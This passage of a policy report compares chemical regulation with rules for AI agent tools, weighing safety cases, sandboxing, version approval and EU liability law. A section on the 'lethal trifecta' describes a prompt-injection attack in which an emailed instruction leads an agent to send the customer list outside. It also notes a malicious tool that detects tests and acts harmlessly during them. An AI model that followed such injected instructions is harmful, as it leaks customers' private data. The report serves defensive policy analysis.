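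In *Taking control*, a paper addressed to the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit, Miotti (2025) criticizes the voluntary policies under which companies test their models for dangerous capabilities as they scale them up. He argues that these policies presume a model is safe until auditors show it is dangerous, the reverse of normal practice in high-risk industries. He wants companies to demonstrate safety before they develop the most powerful systems.

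*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposes that regulators set a maximum acceptable probability for each kind of catastrophe and require developers to show that they stay below it. Its illustrative limits are 1 in 100,000 for AI-enabled biological weapons that create a major global security risk, and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock. These numbers do not come from a formula, but under the rule above, 1 in 100,000 would be right if the loss were about 100,000 times the benefit.

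A developer could make such a demonstration in a safety case, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes as a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable under stated conditions of use. The argument must show that the system meets a specified safety objective, and readers are meant to assume that the system is unsafe unless the argument is convincing.

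A small version for `clean_up_records` might cover one version of the code running on one type of database. Its objective could be that the company can restore any row for 90 days. The programmer would argue that the code only moves rows to an archive that nothing else can delete, and would support this with the source code and a test in which somebody restored the rows. This demands more than a label does. It also requires the programmer to explain why the evidence is enough, which a REACH dossier that only has to be complete does not.

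Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that critics say safety cases create false assurance, since a good one is hard to write and review. Practitioners in other industries mostly consider them effective, but there is little empirical evidence that they work. The many weak REACH waivers are a reason to take the critics seriously. A developer who can satisfy the gatekeeper with a well-written argument has less reason to pay for an experiment, so the quality of the evidence will depend on whether the reviewer has the time and knowledge to reject a bad argument.

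## Where agent tools differ from chemicals, and rules between the two defaults

A solvent with a given composition always has the same hazards, so a sound test of it stays valid. The programmer of `clean_up_records` can change what the tool does without changing its name, so an earlier test may no longer apply. Agent tools differ from chemicals in other ways too, and the differences do not all favor the same default.

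### Changing, testing and undoing

A single approval is less useful when a tool can change without notice. A default-deny rule that checks a tool only once becomes default-allow at the first update, because the new version runs unchecked. A gatekeeper therefore has to check every version or limit what the tool can access, whatever its code does.

Agent tools are cheap to test, which favors default-deny. Some toxicity tests cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, whereas the security officer can run `clean_up_records` on a copy of the database, count the rows and repeat this after each update. The best argument for the 1976 version of TSCA was that it spared companies from testing thousands of substances that nobody suspected of harm, and that argument is much weaker when tests are cheap. But a software test covers only the conditions that the tester tried, so it could miss a tool that archives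 rows from a small table but erases them from a large one. Unlike a chemical, a malicious tool can also be written to detect a test and run harmlessly during it.

The case for default-allow is stronger when harm can be reversed. Nobody can quickly remove PFOA from people's blood, but a company with last night's backup can restore 412 rows in an hour. In the decision rule, a good backup lowers the loss *L*. If it cuts *L* from $99,000 to $1,000, the officer's threshold rises from 1% to 50%, and she should allow `clean_up_records` even though she has learned nothing new about it. For this tool, the company might do better to spend money on backups than on evidence.

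Backups can't undo every harm. Nobody can recall a leaked customer list, and a payment may be just as hard to get back. Backups can restore deleted rows only if somebody notices the loss before newer backups replace the one that contains them. Withdrawing a tool can also leave installed copies in place, as when the postmark-mcp package stayed on users' computers after its developer deleted it from npm.

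### Volunteers and attackers

REACH applies to businesses, which have sales they could lose and an address inspectors can visit. An agent tool may come from a student who gives it away, or from a criminal.

Volunteers earn nothing that could pay for a safety dossier, which is a reason to ask little of toolmakers. But some toolmakers are attackers, and that is a reason to block tools until someone other than the maker has checked them. Paperwork works badly for both groups, because a form that takes a volunteer an evening to fill in takes an attacker no longer, and the attacker expects to profit from it. A gatekeeper would do better to demand things that are easy for honest makers to provide and hard for impostors, such as proof that the maker controls a company's web domain.

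### Containment

A sandbox can make some of the missing evidence unnecessary. If `clean_up_records` runs with no internet access and can reach only a copy of the database, the original rows survive whether the tool archives records or erases them.

REACH has a rough equivalent, since it requires less data on intermediates that a factory keeps under strict control. A household can't contain a paint remover that way, but ordinary users can often contain software themselves.

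Containment weakens the case for a strict default, since a tool that can't reach anything valuable doesn't need to be proven safe. But `clean_up_records` is useless until it changes the real database, so a sandbox only postpones the decision about whether to allow that. If the tool runs on its programmer's own server, the company can limit what data it sends there but not what the server does with that data.

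### Tools that are dangerous together

Tools that are safe separately can be dangerous together, as when they give an agent the "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, notes that access to private data is one of the most common purposes of tools.

Suppose the company's agent has one tool that searches customer records, another that reads incoming email and a third that sends email. All three have accurate labels and pass every test. An attacker then sends the company an email telling the agent to look up every customer and send the list to an outside address. The model can't reliably tell this instruction from one the employee gave, so it may follow it even though none of the tools is defective.

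Chemicals can also interact, but REACH registers each substance separately, and a system that did the same for tools would miss this attack. As the Model Context Protocol's maintainers point out, users routinely mix tools from several servers, so the risk depends on the whole session rather than on any one server.

The risk also grows quickly with the number of tools. If 30% of tools read private data, 30% bring in untrusted content and 30% can send information out, all independently, then a single tool has less than a 3% chance of having all three abilities. An agent with five tools has all three with probability (1 − 0.7⁵)³, or 58%, and with ten tools the chance is 92%. The 30% figures are invented, but they show why approving tools one by one can leave a company with a dangerous set.

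Combinations therefore shift some of the work from catalogs to hosts, because only the host can track which tools an agent has and what it has already read. In one proposal the maintainers quote, the host treats a session as tainted once the agent has read untrusted content, and then either blocks any action that could send data out or asks a person first. In the example, the agent could still read email and search records but could not send the list without the employee's approval.

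Under this rule, the host does the checking and users have to put up with interruptions. The rule could fail because the host has to know what each tool can do, and none of MCP's four hints covers private data. If the host assumes the worst about unlabeled tools, a single one could restrict the whole session. The rule also addresses only theft. An attacker who wants to destroy data needs only an email that the agent reads and a tool such as `clean_up_records`, not a tool that sends anything out.

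### Rules between allowing and blocking

These differences leave room for rules that neither wait for full proof nor ignore its absence. The table lists five.

| Rule | Who pays | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access until the tool has a label | Users, who go without changes the tool would have made | The database, automatically |
| More evidence for tools that can do more damage | The programmer | The catalog |
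| Provisional listing that expires | Early users, who bear the risk, and then the programmer | The catalog, at renewal |
| Approval of one fixed version | Whoever reviews the updates | The host, by comparing fingerprints |
| A deadline for tools already in use | Programmers of old tools, and companies that rely on abandoned ones | The host or the catalog |

Read-only access works best if the database enforces it. The officer gives the server a login that lets it read the customer table but not change it. `clean_up_records` will fail with an error whether it tries to archive records or erase them, and the only consequence for the company is that the cleanup doesn't happen. Google Cloud's policy depends on accurate labels, but a restricted login works even if the label is false. The maintainers describe this as the difference between a hint, which informs a decision, and a contract, which enforces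 it.

The rule is weakest when the programmer adds a label and the tool gains write access, because a false label would then expose the database. The officer should ask for a test at that point. Read-only access also does not stop a tool from leaking what it reads. It might be that few people would choose read-only access voluntarily, since only about 17% of users have turned on GitHub's read-only mode.

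REACH requires more data at higher tonnages partly because a company knows its volume before anyone runs a test. Permissions could serve the same purpose for agent tools, because the officer can see in advance whether a tool will be able to change records or spend money. A catalog might accept a label for a tool that reads public web pages, require a restoration test for one that changes records, and require an independent test for one that can erase them. `clean_up_records` would start in the strictest group, and its programmer could move it to a less strict one by showing that somebody had restored the rows.

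The decision rule suggests how fast the standard of proof should rise as the possible loss grows. If a tool's benefit is $1,000, the officer can accept a 10% chance of harm when the loss would be $9,000, but only a 0.1% chance when it would be $999,000. Someone could evade such a scheme by splitting a dangerous tool into several that look harmless, much as importers could split their volumes among subsidiaries. The strictest group might also lose its volunteers.

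Provisional listing would let programmers find out whether anybody wants a tool before they pay for evidence that it is safe. A catalog could offer `clean_up_records` to at most 100 companies for 90 days, then remove it unless its programmer had filed a test. This would help small producers, who had to pay under REACH before they had many sales. But the first 100 companies would in effect be test subjects. The limit would also contain honest mistakes better than attacks. An attacker can act quickly, as the postmark-mcp developer did when he released his malicious version two days after his first upload, and can return under another name. Provisional listing is therefore safest for tools that have read-only access or run in a sandbox.

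Approving only one specific version of a tool blocks the March rewrite, at least if the code runs on the company's own machines, but it also blocks security fixes. If the version the officer approved in January has a flaw that lets outsiders in, the company keeps the flaw until someone has reviewed the repair. Faster review of urgent fixes would shorten the wait, but attackers would also label their updates urgent.

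A deadline prevents the grandfathering that left many chemicals untested under TSCA. The maker of a host could announce that tools that can delete data need a label by June and all others by December, as REACH set earlier dates for larger volumes. A company that already relied on `clean_up_records` would have until June to get an answer from the tool's programmer. If the programmer had abandoned the tool, the company would have to test it or replace it. The deadline could fail if programmers copy labels from a template at the last minute, or if the host's maker keeps postponing it, as EPA did with PFAS reporting.

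### Paying for harm afterward

All of these rules require somebody to check a tool before it does damage. The main alternative is liability, which lets anyone offer a tool but makes the maker pay if it causes harm. Harmless tools then don't have to wait for approval, and each maker can decide how much testing is worthwhile.

This works only if makers expect to pay. Suppose a $300 test would let a programmer fix a mistake, cutting the chance of a $99,000 loss from 20% to 1%. If he always had to compensate the victim in full, the test would reduce his expected payout by $18,810. If only one victim in ten won compensation, it would still reduce it by $1,881. But if he also had only $1,000 to lose, the reduction would be just $19, and he would skip the test. Liability therefore affects an established company much more than it affects a volunteer, and it has almost no effect on an anonymous attacker.

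The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers liable for defective products even if they were not at fault. It explicitly covers software, including cloud software, and applies to products that reach the market after December 8, 2026. The original text gave the date as December 9, but the *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected it in May.

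The directive takes effect through national laws, which member states must have in place by December 9, and many will be late. Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026), lawyers at Reed Smith, found in September that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, while twelve other countries had drafts. Germany's parliament passed its law on October 8, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026), but on December 4 Austria still had only a ministry's draft.

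The directive also has some grandfathering, because tools already on the market stay under the old rules. But a substantially modified tool counts as a new product. If the programmer rewrites `clean_up_records` so that it erases rows instead of archiving them, the change would probably count as substantial, because it alters what the tool does and increases the risk. Manufacturers also remain liable for defects in updates they control. Liability can therefore cover later changes to a tool, which a single approval cannot.

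### Who has to prove the defect

Under the directive, the injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But once she has made a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer doesn't. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, she only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The manufacturer can rebut each presumption. In this report's terms, the directive lowers the standard of proof but leaves the burden on the injured person. According to its preamble, lawmakers wanted to avoid reversing that burden.

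These rules reduce the reward for strategic ignorance but don't remove it. A programmer who has never tested his tool still has no test results to disclose. However, he can't escape liability by showing that he didn't know about a defect. He would have to prove that nobody could have discovered it with the most advanced knowledge available.

Courts must also consider a product's labeling when they decide whether it is defective, so falsely labeling a tool as read-only would count against the programmer. Even an honest warning would not necessarily protect him, since a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe.

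National laws may differ on some of these points. Lanphear and colleagues report that Finland and Sweden dropped the word "excessive" from their drafts, which could make the presumptions easier to trigger. Denmark's draft comes closer to reversing the burden of proof for distributors. According to Covington (2025), another law firm, the draft would make them liable for damage unless they could show they were not at fault. A catalog that counted as a distributor would then have good reason to keep records of its reviews.

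### What the directive leaves out

The company with the 412 missing rows could not claim under the directive, because only natural persons can. The directive also excludes data used for professional purposes, even if the owner uses them privately too. It would cover a family whose photographs a tool had erased, unless they could restore them from a backup at no cost. It would also cover pipes that burst because a tool had shut off a home's heating.

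The directive also mostly excludes theft through the lethal trifecta, because a privacy breach or a purely financial loss does not by itself trigger liability. Victims would have to rely on data protection law, a contract or other national rules. Contracts may not help much, since ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes.

Volunteers are largely exempt, since the directive does not apply to free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. If a company builds such a tool into its own product, an injured person can claim from that company. The cost then falls on a company that can pay and had the chance to test the tool.

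The liability of a host's maker is less clear. The maker is liable for a component that it supplies or whose connection it authorizes, but not merely for making a connection possible or recommending certain brands. A host that lets users connect any server is therefore probably safe from claims over a third party's tool, but one that reviews tools and presents them as part of its product may not be. If courts read the rule this way, it could discourage the companies best placed to check tools from checking them.

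The European Commission proposed separate liability rules for AI in 2022 but withdrew them in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new rules in October 2026, while the center-right argued that the EU's AI Act was enough.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act (*Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2024) sets security requirements that software must meet before it is sold. It is closer to default-deny, but most of it is not yet in force. *CRA Reporting* (Brombach, 2026) gives December 2027 as the date for full implementation.

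One duty already in force since September 11, 2026 requires manufacturers to report both severe security incidents and any vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting. According to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026), they must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a full notification within 72. This should help when an honest maker discovers an attack, but it would have done little about postmark-mcp, because its developer would have had to report himself.

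The act has gaps for agent tools. It exempts open-source software that its makers do not monetize. It covers remote processing only if the product's manufacturer is responsible for the software and the product needs that processing to work, so a tool that an unrelated company runs as a cloud service may not be covered. The act also deals with security flaws, and erasing rows exactly as a tool's programmer intended may not count as one.

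The two laws reinforce each other where both apply. A court must presume that a product is defective if it does not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the damage in question. A manufacturer that ignores the act's security requirements could therefore find it harder to defend against a later claim.

No law in force appears to set a default for unlabeled agent tools. Under MCP's standard, hosts should assume the worst about such a tool but need not block it. The Cyber Resilience Act may come closest to setting a default once its main duties apply. *Essential cybersecurity requirements and definitions* (2025) reproduces the Act's requirement that products have a "secure by default configuration" where the manufacturer's risk assessment makes this applicable. A regulator could argue that a commercial host fails this requirement if it runs unlabeled tools without asking anyone,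 but the host's maker could disagree because the wording is general.
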